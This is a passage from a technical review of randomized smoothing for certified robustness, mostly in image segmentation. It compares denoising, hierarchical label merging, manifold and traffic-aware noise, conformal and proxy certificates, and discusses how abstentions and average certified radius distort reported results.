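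On Cityscapes, shrinking the images works better than denoising them. At σ = 0.5, the noise-trained HRNet abstained on 10% of pixels at half size and reached 86% certified accuracy, while the best result with denoising was 32% abstention and 68% certified accuracy. On PASCAL-Context, denoising with the transformer reached 54% certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, compared with 23% for the noise-trained HRNet on quarter-size images, although part of that difference comes from the transformer being a stronger network.

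The denoiser increased the time for a full-size Cityscapes image from 93 to 131 seconds. Running the denoiser in many steps instead of one takes far longer and gave worse results. With the transformer on Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, abstentions rose from 36% to 50%. A diffusion model is a generative model, and over many steps it starts to replace parts of the image with generated content. In one example, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared.

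Medical images gave better results. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) compared a network trained on noisy images and run without denoising to one trained on clean images and run with denoising. Each cell below gives the share of abstentions, followed by the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. For the X-rays, the Dice score is for the lungs.

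| σ | X-rays, no denoising | X-rays, denoising | Skin lesions, no denoising | Skin lesions, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% (0.96) | 5% (0.95) | 7% (0.79) | 3% (0.85) |
| 0.5 | 13% (0.89) | 8% (0.94) | 6% (0.41) | 4% (0.83) |
| 1.0 | 24% (0.07) | 12% (0.90) | 1% (0.00) | 6% (0.77) |

On X-rays, denoising halved the share of abstained pixels at σ = 1. The images need less shrinking than street scenes, and lungs are large, which probably helps. Results were worse for small structures such as the collarbones, whose Dice score fell to 0.28 at σ = 1 even with denoising. On skin lesions at σ = 1, the network without denoising abstained on only 1% of pixels because it had collapsed, and its score was zero. The Dice scores leave out abstained pixels, so they can overstate the performance of a method that abstains on the difficult ones.

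### Several denoising runs for each vote

Denoising in many steps is itself random, so the same noisy copy can turn into a different picture on each run, which spreads the votes across classes. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of reducing this effect on 250 ImageNet images.

One way to strengthen the model under noise is to run the random part of the denoising five times on each noisy copy of the input and take the majority label. If one label wins 70% of the runs from a given copy and a single rival wins the rest, the majority of five runs returns the first label 84% of the time. A label that wins only 45% of the runs wins the majority 41% of the time, so the method strengthens whichever label leads. The five runs must count as one vote in the statistical test because they all start from the same noisy copy.

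The other is guided denoising. It starts from pure noise and takes 20 steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates a clean image, and the program shifts the estimate towards the real input and adds fresh noise. Each step reveals a little about the input. Views of the input at noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveal as much in total as a single view at level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two views of the input at noise level 1.41σ are equivalent to one at σ. The program gives each pixel a budget of 1/σ² and stops the guidance when that budget runs out. The remaining steps run without the input, and the usual radius formula holds.

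The algorithm printed in the paper starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ², so anyone implementing it should check this value. The two budgets are equal at σ = 1, but at σ = 2 the printed one is twice the permitted amount, and the resulting certificates would be too large. If the experiments used the printed version, the guided results at σ = 1.5 and σ = 2 are too favourable.

The next table gives the percentage of images with a certified correct label. The figure in brackets also counts images where the procedure abstained but the leading label was correct.

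| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step denoising | 62.0 (69.6) | 38.4 (55.2) | 26.8 (46.8) |
| Many steps, unguided | 57.6 (68.4) | 40.0 (58.0) | 25.6 (46.4) |
| Many steps, unguided, five runs per vote | 61.6 (68.4) | 45.6 (55.2) | 31.2 (45.2) |
| Guided | 58.8 (68.8) | 40.8 (58.0) | 27.6 (47.6) |
| Guided, five runs per vote | 60.4 (68.8) | 46.8 (57.2) | 32.0 (46.8) |
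| Guided, then a single final step | 61.2 (70.0) | 44.8 (60.0) | 31.2 (48.0) |

For guided denoising at σ = 1.5, using five runs per vote reduced the share of images with a correct label but no certificate from 17% to 10%. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report that the vast majority of changed outputs were abstentions that became certified. When voting turned a correct label into a wrong one, the procedure abstained on that image anyway, so certified accuracy did not fall.

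Five runs helped the unguided method about as much as the guided one, so this gain does not depend on the guidance or its budget. The extra runs require more computation for each of the 10,000 votes per image. Single-step denoising, the simplest method, was still the best at σ = 1. With only 250 images, a difference of one or two points is only a few images.

### Correcting the denoiser's errors

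A single denoising step leaves an error in the picture. If ε is the noise that the program added, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The labelling network therefore receives images that differ from those it was trained on, and the same estimation error does more damage at a higher σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that, on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and the denoised image grew steadily with the noise level.

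To fix this, they fine-tune the classifier and leave the diffusion model unchanged. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it slightly to increase the classifier's error, denoise the noisy image, and train the classifier on the result. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images certified correctly at each radius.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, no denoising | 75 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
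| Denoising, original classifier | 61 | 45 | 31 | 23 |
| Denoising, fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images | 70 | 57 | 49 | 43 |
| Denoising, fine-tuned on misleading denoised images | 70 | 63 | 55 | 47 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which needs no search for misleading noise and is the sensible first step. At a radius of 1.0, it raised certified accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the misleading images added another four. At small radii, a well-trained network without a denoiser is as good or better. This comparison is inexact because the SmoothAdv figures come from that method's own paper.

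On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 54% with the original classifier to 59% with ordinary fine-tuning and 64% with misleading images. Accuracy without a required radius rose from 73% to 79%. This test used only 100 images, so each percentage point represents one image. Fine-tuning also removes the main convenience of denoising, which is that a finished network can be used without retraining.

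### What heavy denoising destroys

A denoiser can only estimate details that the noise has erased. To measure the effect on performance, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, added noise to unattacked images, denoised them once and passed them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. Heavy denoising lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6% and segmentation mIoU from 79.3% to 61.3%. Larger versions of the network lost about as much. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat, and the segmentation map was empty.

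Light denoising barely reduced performance, with 95.5% accuracy and an mIoU of 79.0%. But with this diffusion model's usual noise schedule, the light setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.02, compared with about 1 for the heavy setting, for pixel values between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.75, a σ of 0.02 gives a certified radius of only about 0.013, so the result does not show that denoising preserves performance at the noise levels people use for certification.

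Belousov and colleagues measured accuracy after one denoising pass, without votes or certificates. A majority vote over many noisy copies can recover some of the lost accuracy, but not an object that the denoiser removes from most copies. In that case, the smoothed model may certify the background in its place.

### Is a Laplace-Bridged certificate as strong as a sampled one?

More votes are the right remedy for sampling abstentions, but they take time. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing simulates the votes instead, which reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds in the 2026 paper. However, a label that passes the test with simulated votes may not have the same guarantee.

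Because the method treats most of the network as linear around the input, the class scores under noise follow a normal distribution centred on the scores for the clean input. The method also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. It then converts the normal distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of class probabilities. Each list counts as a vote for the class with the highest probability.

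The linear assumption is the weak point. It holds for small perturbations, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of about 28, while the radii are around 1. A network that is stable near the clean image can still fail completely at that distance. The paper proves a bound on the approximation error between the normal and Dirichlet distributions, but this bound contains an unspecified constant, is not included in the radius, and does not cover the difference between the simulated votes and the network's real ones.

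Results in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* show how widely certification rates from real and simulated votes can differ. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on clean images at σ = 0.5, 100,000 real votes certified the correct label for 8.4% of images, while simulated votes certified it for 85.4%. A sample of 100,000 real votes would miss very few true majorities, so roughly three quarters of the images received a certificate for a label that lacked the majority the certificate depends on. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%. These results are better explained as false certificates than as stronger robustness, which is how the paper presents them.

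The results of noise training support the same conclusion. It raised the share certified with real votes from 8.4% to 63.4% but slightly lowered the share certified with simulated votes. Someone who chose a network by its simulated results would therefore pick the one trained without noise, which performs far worse under real noise.

The simulated certificate is therefore weaker than the sampled one and cannot replace it where a proof is required. A user who still wants the speed can check the simulated certificate by drawing 1,000 real votes for each of 100 inputs it certified. If the real vote shares often fall below the simulated lower bounds, the certificates are unreliable for that network.

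Voráček's betting method, included in the same comparison, saves most of the certification time without this risk. It uses real votes and stops as soon as the answer is clear. With noise-trained networks, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8 and certified 63.6% of images, practically the same as with the full sample. On ImageNet, it took 25 seconds instead of 124 and certified 56.4% instead of 56.5%.

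## Reducing abstentions by changing what is guaranteed

Noise training and denoising try to make the base model's votes agree more often. They keep the same guarantee, which is that each certified pixel has one fine-grained label that is stable under every change of norm below R. A user can also reduce abstentions by accepting a different guarantee, such as a broader label, protection against fewer kinds of change, or a result that holds in most cases instead of all. This can sharply reduce the share of abstained pixels without making the network more stable, so comparisons of that share must also state what each method guarantees.

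### Coarser labels

If noise makes the network alternate between *car* and *truck* at a pixel, both labels may fall short of the threshold even though almost every vote is for a vehicle. In 2024, Anani and colleagues introduced ADAPTIVECERTIFY, which can certify such a pixel as *vehicle*. It needs a hierarchy of labels, fixed in advance, in which each label has at most one parent. In their hierarchy for Cityscapes, *bus* belongs to *vehicle*, and *vehicle* belongs to *dynamic obstacle*.

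1. The base model processes a small first sample of noisy copies. For each pixel, the procedure averages the network's class scores and makes the label with the highest average the candidate.
2. The gap between the two highest averages determines the level of the hierarchy. With the settings for Cityscapes, a gap above 0.25 keeps the fine label, and a smaller gap moves the pixel up a level.
3. The procedure replaces the candidate with its ancestor at that level, for example *car* with *vehicle*.
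4. The base model labels n fresh noisy copies. The procedure converts each vote to its ancestor at the pixel's level before counting, so *car* and *truck* both count as *vehicle*.
5. The counts go through the same binomial test as in SEGCERTIFY, with the Bonferroni correction. Pixels that pass keep their label, with the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), and the procedure abstains on the rest.

Suppose a Cityscapes pixel gets 55 votes for *car*, 43 for *truck* and 2 for *building*. At τ = 0.75, a label needs 98 of 100 votes, so SEGCERTIFY abstains. ADAPTIVECERTIFY counts the *car* and *truck* votes together as 98 votes for *vehicle* and certifies the pixel as *vehicle*.

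Implementations of step 2 should pick the finest level the gap allows, as described in the paper's text, because the printed formula would pick the coarsest.

### Why merging labels should not add abstentions

Every vote for *car* is also a vote for *vehicle*, so merging classes cannot lower the candidate's vote count or raise its p-value, and a pixel that passes the test as *car* would also pass as *vehicle*. Anani and colleagues conclude that ADAPTIVECERTIFY never abstains more than the flat method, SEGCERTIFY. This holds strictly only if both methods use the same votes, the same correction and the same candidate. The candidates can differ, because SEGCERTIFY picks the label with the most votes and ADAPTIVECERTIFY picks the one with the highest average score. ADAPTIVECERTIFY may therefore abstain on a few pixels that SEGCERTIFY certifies.

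An attacker who changes the image may also change the level of the hierarchy that the procedure picks. This does not break the certificate, although switching between noise levels would. If *vehicle* has a probability above τ on the original image, it keeps more than half the votes everywhere within the radius. Any label correctly certified on the altered image also has more than half. The two labels must therefore share some votes, which in this kind of hierarchy means that one contains the other. The attacker can turn *vehicle* into *car*, *dynamic obstacle* or an abstention, but not into *building*.

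ADAPTIVECERTIFY picks the level from separate samples because choosing a hypothesis after seeing the test votes usually invalidates the test. For nested labels, this precaution is stricter than necessary. A procedure could take only the candidate from the first sample, count the votes for it and each of its ancestors in the second, and return the finest label that passes. It could issue a false certificate only if the coarsest of these labels with true probability at or below τ passed, which happens with probability at most α/N. This procedure keeps every fine label that the flat method would certify from the same candidate, whereas ADAPTIVECERTIFY sometimes drops one because the gap in the first sample was small.

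The user loses the distinction between the merged labels. This matters little for *car* and *truck* if a vehicle has to avoid both, but it matters more at higher levels of the Cityscapes hierarchy, which puts *building* and *person* together under *obstacle*. A planner that slows down near pedestrians cannot use *obstacle* to decide when to do so. The hierarchy should therefore be designed around the decisions that depend on the labels. If a decision depends only on whether a surface is drivable, the system can convert every vote to *drivable* or *not drivable* and certify that label directly.

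### Certified Information Gain

Certified accuracy is no longer a fair measure once labels can be merged, because a method could reach 100% by labelling every pixel *everything*. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correctly certified pixel by how specific its label is. If the dataset has C fine classes and the certified label covers G of them, the pixel scores

1 − log(G)/log(C).

A pixel scores zero if its label is wrong or the method abstains on it. The Certified Information Gain (CIG) of an image is the average score of all its pixels. For a flat method, G is always 1, so the CIG equals certified accuracy.

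Cityscapes has 19 classes. If *vehicle* covers six of them (car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle), a pixel correctly certified as *vehicle* scores 1 − log(6)/log(19) = 0.39. Suppose a flat method certifies 80% of an image's pixels correctly, mislabels 5% and abstains on 15%. If merging turns two thirds of those abstentions into correct *vehicle* labels, abstentions fall to 5% of pixels and the CIG rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

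Changing a pixel's label from a correct *car* to *vehicle* lowers its score by 0.61, while replacing an abstention with *vehicle* raises it by 0.39. For a group of pixels that would all be certified as *vehicle*, merging therefore raises the CIG only if fewer than 39% of them would otherwise have received a correct fine label.

Scores from different datasets are not comparable. A label that covers six classes scores 0.39 on Cityscapes but 0.65 on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes. The formula also treats all distinctions as equally important, so a label that merges person with rider scores the same as one that merges person with wall if both cover the same number of classes.

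### What merging achieved

The next table compares the two methods on 200 images from each dataset at τ = 0.75. Each cell gives the abstained share, with the CIG in brackets.

| Dataset | σ = 0.25, flat | σ = 0.25, adaptive | σ = 0.5, flat | σ = 0.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7% (0.89) | 5% (0.90) | 26% (0.41) | 15% (0.44) |
| ACDC | 21% (0.67) | 16% (0.68) | 26% (0.25) | 18% (0.27) |
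| PASCAL-Context | 20% (0.57) | 16% (0.58) | 41% (0.15) | 36% (0.16) |
| COCO-Stuff | 20% (0.58) | 13% (0.60) | 45% (0.31) | 32% (0.35) |

The share of abstained pixels falls much more than CIG rises. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, the method certified an extra 11% of pixels, but CIG rose by only 0.03. Many of the new labels must therefore be very broad or wrong, unless the method also coarsened many labels that were already correct. Merging labels does not correct the errors of a network that mislabels much of the image under strong noise.

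The small gains in CIG may also be slightly overstated. Anani and colleagues tried more than 63 settings for the gap thresholds and kept those with the highest CIG on the first 100 test images of each dataset, which are half of the 200 in the table. The lower abstained share depends less on this tuning, since merging can only add votes.

The benefit varies greatly between classes. On COCO-Stuff, the certified share of *toaster* pixels rose by 65 percentage points. *Road* on ACDC gained nothing because it has no parent that the method can use. On Cityscapes, merging removed similar shares of the abstentions at boundaries (29%) and elsewhere (27%).

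Anani and colleagues also tested versions that labeled every pixel at the same coarse level. These certified more pixels than ADAPTIVECERTIFY but had a lower CIG, because they used coarse labels even where fine labels were stable.

### Noise along the directions in which the data vary

Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise to every pixel, but real images of faces differ mainly in features such as pose, skin tone or the shape of the mouth. In Randomized Manifold Smoothing (November 2026), Niazi and colleagues add noise only along the directions in which such features vary.

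For each input, their program finds the 500 most similar images in a dataset. Principal component analysis then gives the main directions in which these neighbours differ and the variance λ along each one. The program adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²λ along each direction. Dividing each direction by √λ makes the noise equally strong in all of them, so the ordinary radius theorem applies. In the original image space, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends σΦ⁻¹(τ)√λ along each direction, so it reaches further in directions where the neighbours differ more.

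On the face-segmentation network from the earlier experiments, the results at τ = 0.75 were as follows.

| σ | Abstained, ordinary | Abstained, manifold | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Certified accuracy, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 13.8% | 27% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 8.8% | 30.6% | 27% | 68% |

At σ = 1, ordinary smoothing abstains less only because of its prediction collapse.

Ordinary smoothing and manifold smoothing add different amounts of noise at the same σ. On the face images used for classification, the typical norm of the noise at σ = 0.5 was 194 for ordinary smoothing and 30 for manifold smoothing. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran a test with matched amounts of noise on 100 images, using the smile classifier, but they measured certified accuracy, not abstentions.

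| Type of noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise, same σ | 45% | 45% |
| Ordinary noise, reduced to the same norm | 80% | 47% |
| Same norm and same directions, equally strong in each | 89% | 82% |
| Manifold smoothing | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, weaker noise accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points gained. At σ = 1, it accounts for only 2 of 41, and most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the directions in which the neighbours differ. Using different noise strengths in those directions adds 2 to 4 points.

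Niazi and colleagues do not report a segmentation test that compares the two methods at equal noise strength. If the ratio of the two norms is similar for segmentation, manifold smoothing at σ = 0.5 uses as much noise as ordinary smoothing at about σ = 0.08. With slightly more noise, at σ = 0.1, ordinary smoothing reached 90% certified accuracy, so it abstained on less than 10% of pixels. Manifold smoothing may therefore abstain more than ordinary smoothing at equal noise strength.

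Manifold smoothing can certify larger changes than ordinary smoothing because it adds noise in far fewer directions. A classification image has 150,528 input values, and 500 neighbours define at most 499 directions. Noise of a given norm is about 17 times stronger in each direction when it is spread over 500 directions instead of 150,528, so the certificate extends about 17 times as far for the same vote share. The certificate does not cover any other direction, so a change stays inside the ellipsoid only if it is an exact combination of the few hundred permitted directions. An attacker who alters individual pixels will almost certainly leave it. Manifold smoothing therefore measures stability under natural variation and gives no protection against ordinary adversarial perturbations.

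Even within the ellipsoid, the guarantee holds only if the noise distribution stays fixed when the input changes. A deployed system would look up new neighbours for every image it receives, including an altered one, which could change the noise distribution. Choosing σ separately for each input causes the same problem. The certificate is therefore better suited to auditing a model on known images than to protecting a deployed one.

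Natural variation can also change the correct answer. According to Niazi and colleagues, the noise visibly alters smiles and opens or closes mouths. If a certified region for the smile detector contains both smiling and unsmiling versions of a face, the single label certified for the region is wrong for some of them. Users should look at samples from a large region before treating its size as an advantage.

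The method needs data in which similar inputs line up, such as cropped and centred faces. Niazi and colleagues consider ordinary photographs an unsolved case, because moving an object by a few pixels changes many input values. In one run with 500 neighbours, certifying one face took 26 seconds. The votes took less than 8 of those seconds. In some other runs, the neighbour search alone took more than 200 seconds.

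### Noise only on what an attacker controls

In network intrusion detection, knowing what an attacker controls can identify the relevant directions. A remote attacker can choose the size of a packet but not how many bytes the server sends back. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, from July 2026, adds noise only to features that the attacker sets directly. In CIC-IDS-2018, a standard dataset of network traffic, these are 14 of 25 features, including the destination port, packet counts and several control flags. The radius formula stays the same, but the radius covers only changes to those 14 features.

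For the language model LLaMA3-8B on this dataset, the traffic-aware method abstained on 8% of samples at σ = 0.25, compared with 68% for ordinary smoothing. Most of that gap comes from the baseline's mismatched training noise. Compared with a baseline trained with noise on all features, the paper reports a reduction in abstentions of 19 percentage points. On another dataset, HIKARI-2021, the baseline trained this way certified 99% of samples correctly with the same language model, compared with 82% for the traffic-aware method, even though the baseline's guarantee covered all features.

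Restricting the noise does not always reduce abstention. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the method abstained on 78% of samples with LLaMA3-8B, compared with 76% for ordinary smoothing. With Qwen3-8B, the rates were 60% and 27%. Training on four noisy copies of each sample instead of two lowered the method's abstention rates to 12% with LLaMA3-8B and 3% with Qwen3-8B, so the main cause of abstention had been the base model's instability under noise.

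The choice of features affects what the certificate means more than it affects certified accuracy. In a control experiment with models trained on noise in all features, average certified accuracy was 70% when certification used noise on the controllable features and 72% when it used noise on the same number of randomly chosen features. The reason to choose the controllable features is that the certificate then covers changes an attacker can make.

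Several realistic attacks remain outside the guarantee:

- **Indirect changes.** The certificate does not cover features such as the average time between packets in both directions, which an attacker can influence through sustained behaviour. Sending more packets may change these features as well, so even an attack that starts with controllable features can leave the certified region.
- **A compromised server.** The method treats the server's responses as fixed. An attacker who controls the server can change them.
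- **Flipping a flag.** A control flag is either 0 or 1, so flipping it is a change of norm 1. With 200 votes at σ = 0.25, no certified radius can exceed 0.46.
- **Small changes to many features.** Changing all 14 features by 0.05 each gives a norm of 0.19. With LLaMA3-8B, 76% of samples were correct and certified at a radius of 0.05, but only 69% at 0.19.

The third gap arises because an attacker who can set a flag has no reason to stay within the radius. It is easy to miss because the paper describes the certificate as conservative for flags, correctly reasoning that a change within the radius is too small to flip one. A larger σ could cover one flipped flag if the votes remain consistent enough.

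### Guarantees for random changes

Smoothing guarantees a label against every change within the radius. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) considers a random change instead of the worst one. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that takes a sample of past values and estimates a range that should contain most future values.

The simplest version draws random images uniformly from the ball of radius R around the input and runs the ordinary base model on them. A first set of draws gives a range for each output score, centered on the average and extending to the largest deviation from it. A second set, of 921 draws for Cityscapes, determines how much to widen or narrow these ranges so that they contain all the scores for 920 of the images. This gives 99.7% confidence that the scores for another random image from the ball will all fall within the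 ranges with probability at least 99%. A pixel counts as robust if the bottom of its label's range is above the top of every other label's range.

On 200 Cityscapes images and at six radii, the conformal method left 0.064% to 0.076% of pixels uncertified, while SEGCERTIFY abstained on 7% to 39%. The conformal method took 210 seconds per image. It certifies the ordinary network's own labels, so the user does not have to deploy a smoothed model.

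The uncertified share hardly changes when the radius grows from 0.17 to 0.82, which suggests that the random images barely test the network. Each image has 6.3 million colour values, so nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, and a random change spreads its norm over all the values. The typical change per value is 0.017 of a brightness step on the 255-step scale at a radius of 0.17, and 0.084 of a step at 0.82. By comparison, smoothing at σ = 0.25 changes a typical value by 64 steps.

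A linear example shows how such a test can miss an adversarial input. Suppose a pixel's label changes once the image moves 0.1 in one direction. An attacker with a budget of 0.17 can easily move it that far by following the network's gradient. A random change of norm 0.17 moves the image only about 0.00007 in that direction. The label changes in less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the ball, so no feasible number of random draws would find a change, and the conformal method would certify the pixel. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, the pixel keeps its original label with probability Φ(0.1/0.25) = 0.66, which is below τ = 0.75, so SEGCERTIFY correctly abstains.

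More random draws would not solve this problem, because the guarantee is true as stated. It allows the network to fail on up to 1% of the ball, and the adversarial inputs take up far less than that. The paper suggests using robust conformal inference to extend the method to a worst-case distribution. This allows for some difference between the assumed distribution and the real one, but an allowance for moderate shifts would not cover an attacker who always submits the same harmful input, which is an extreme shift.

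Uniform sampling is more informative when a change has few degrees of freedom. If only the overall brightness can vary, random draws cover the whole range evenly, and the network can fail on at most 1% of it. When millions of pixels can change independently, the guarantee is suitable only for disturbances that nobody chooses deliberately. Even then, the radii in the comparison are so small that the changes would be much weaker than visible camera noise.

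### Guarantees for most inputs

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues (November 2026) approve an input when a calibrated score is high enough. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the clean inputs the system will receive, but it still allows the attacker to choose the worst change within the radius.

| Method | Changes covered for one input | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
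| Ordinary smoothing | Every change within the radius | Each input, up to the failure probability α |
| Conformal inference with uniform draws | At least 99% of random changes within the radius | Each input, with 99.7% confidence |
| Proxy certificate | Every change within the radius | All but a chosen share of future inputs, on average |

The user chooses the permitted rate of false approvals, for example 5%. A false approval is an input that the system approves although an attack has changed its label. Since the calibration images are clean, the rate measured on them has to be lower than 5% to leave room for attacks. One of the paper's two calibration rules gets this margin from the smoothing bound. For a radius r, the permitted rate on noisy copies of clean images is

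Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. The formula is the worst-case bound on how far a label's probability can fall, applied here to how far the rate of false approvals can rise.

In an ImageNet experiment with these values, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images using 2,000 network runs per image. The proxy alone certified fewer images, 56%, but needed only one run for the certificate and 50 to choose the label. A combined version, which used ordinary smoothing whenever the proxy rejected an image, certified 72% with an average of 829 runs per image. The two extra percentage points are images that only the proxy certified, and they have only the marginal guarantee.

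The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, including those the system rejects. If the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approvals could be false without violating the guarantee. The false approvals could all fall on one rare kind of image, since the guarantee does not hold separately for each class or group. The limit also applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one particular set can exceed 5%.

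The clean inputs must resemble the calibration data. This condition holds if an attacker can only alter images from ordinary traffic, but not if the attacker also chooses the scene, for example by repeatedly submitting an unusual object on which the proxy fails. Ordinary smoothing does not need this condition because it tests each input separately.

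## Reporting and judging results that include abstentions

The same certification run can have an accuracy of 60%, 80% or 86%, depending on how the report treats abstained inputs, as the ten made-up inputs below show. Suppose CERTIFY used σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and n = 1,000 votes, so a candidate label needed 550 votes to pass.

| Input | Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on p | Radius | Candidate label |
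|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | correct |
| 2 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.99 | correct |
| 3 | 950 | 0.925 | 0.72 | correct |
| 4 | 850 | 0.812 | 0.44 | correct |
| 5 | 700 | 0.653 | 0.20 | correct |
| 6 | 650 | 0.602 | 0.13 | wrong |
| 7 | 600 | 0.551 | 0.06 | correct |
| 8 | 540 | below 0.5 | abstained | correct |
| 9 | 520 | below 0.5 | abstained | correct |
| 10 | 450 | below 0.5 | abstained | wrong |

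The next table shows two sets of scores for this run, both from the same model and votes. In the last column, the procedure also abstains whenever the lower bound is 0.75 or less, so it abstains on inputs 5, 6 and 7 as well.

| Figure | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained share | 30% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy, over all inputs | 60% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
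| Accuracy over certified inputs only | 86% | 100% |
| Certified with a wrong label | 10% | 0% |
| Mean radius of correct, certified inputs | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Mean radius over all inputs, counting the rest as zero | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy if every input gets its candidate label | 80% | 80% |

### What a method can gain by abstaining more

Certified accuracy divides by all inputs and gives abstentions no credit, so extra abstentions can never raise it. Cohen and colleagues count only certificates with at least a chosen radius, and the choice affects the score. This run scores 60% if any positive radius counts and 30% if the radius must be at least 0.5.

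When abstentions increase, accuracy over certified inputs and the mean radius of correct, certified inputs can both rise, because the weakest cases drop out of the average. Neither figure means much without the abstention rate. A low abstention rate can also mislead, since a model that predicts the same label for every input hardly abstains at all.

Massena and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should penalise abstentions, because they hinder any system that relies on the segmentation. Certified accuracy does this, but it penalises an abstention as much as a certified wrong label. For some users a wrong label is much worse. If a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of c, the total penalty in the example is 1 + 3c under the original rule and 6c under the stricter rule, so the stricter rule is better when c is less than a third. Readers can only do this calculation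 if a report gives the share of certified wrong labels separately.

Certified accuracy is also not a fair measure when a method may return broader labels such as *vehicle*, so Anani and colleagues replaced it with Certified Information Gain.

### Which inputs count towards the mean radius

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes that people can understand and then derive the label from them. The paper counts abstentions as errors when computing accuracy, but averages the radius over only the correct, non-abstained inputs. In one of its tests, random noise flips some of the attributes, and the radius is the number of flips that cannot change the label. More noise could lower the accuracy while raising the mean radius.

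Part of that increase may come from the certificate, since stronger noise can support a larger radius. But the average also covers different inputs at each noise level. In the example above, the mean rose from 0.61 to 0.85 although no input's radius changed.

Zhang and colleagues report both figures, so readers can correct for this by multiplying accuracy by the mean radius of correct inputs. The result is the mean radius over all inputs, with failures counted as zero (0.60 × 0.61 = 0.36 in the example). The study tested only generated images on which the two models under comparison agreed, and it counted a prediction as correct if it matched that shared label. Its accuracy therefore measures agreement with the models' earlier shared prediction, which may be wrong.

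The mean certified radius over all inputs is called the average certified radius (ACR). More abstentions cannot raise it, but it has other faults, which Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They compare two models on a task with two equally common classes, at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always returns the same class, so it is right on half the inputs and its votes are unanimous. The other is right on every input, with p = 0.9. The last row below extends their example to the usual sample count.

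| Votes per input | ACR, always the same class | ACR, right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The useless model scores higher in three of the four rows, and the ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows. This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising one input's p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the ACR as raising another input's p from 0 to 0.76.

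To show that training can exploit this, Sun and colleagues built a method that concentrates on easy images. It discards hard images partway through training, shows the easiest images more often and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. The table compares this method with plain noise training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training | ACR | Certified accuracy, any radius | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
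|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.56 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.76 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The ACR rose by a third, although the new model fails on more images, by abstaining or by giving the wrong label. It is still the better choice for someone who needs a radius of 1.0, but a single average doesn't show this trade-off. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the model and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

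Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each. When studies use different numbers of votes, they recommend publishing the distribution of p, measured with a large sample such as 100,000 votes, so that readers could work out the results at other thresholds and sample counts. In their plots, p is the probability of the correct label, so inputs that consistently get a wrong label and inputs whose votes are too split to certify any label both appear at the low end. Estimating the share of abstentions also requires the distribution of the leading label's probability.

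### When to force a label

*Robust Privacy* uses smoothing to protect private data. If all nearby inputs receive the same label, the label reveals little about the exact input. The study reports abstentions in one experiment and forbids them in another, and both choices are well justified.

The first experiment measures certified radii on medical insurance records. An input that fails the test has no radius, so leaving abstentions out would overstate the guarantee. The second experiment measures an attack that reconstructs faces by submitting images and tracking how the label changes. Here the model always returns the majority label instead of abstaining, since an attack that failed only because of abstentions would not show that the protection works. With σ = 0.1 and 100 votes, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%.

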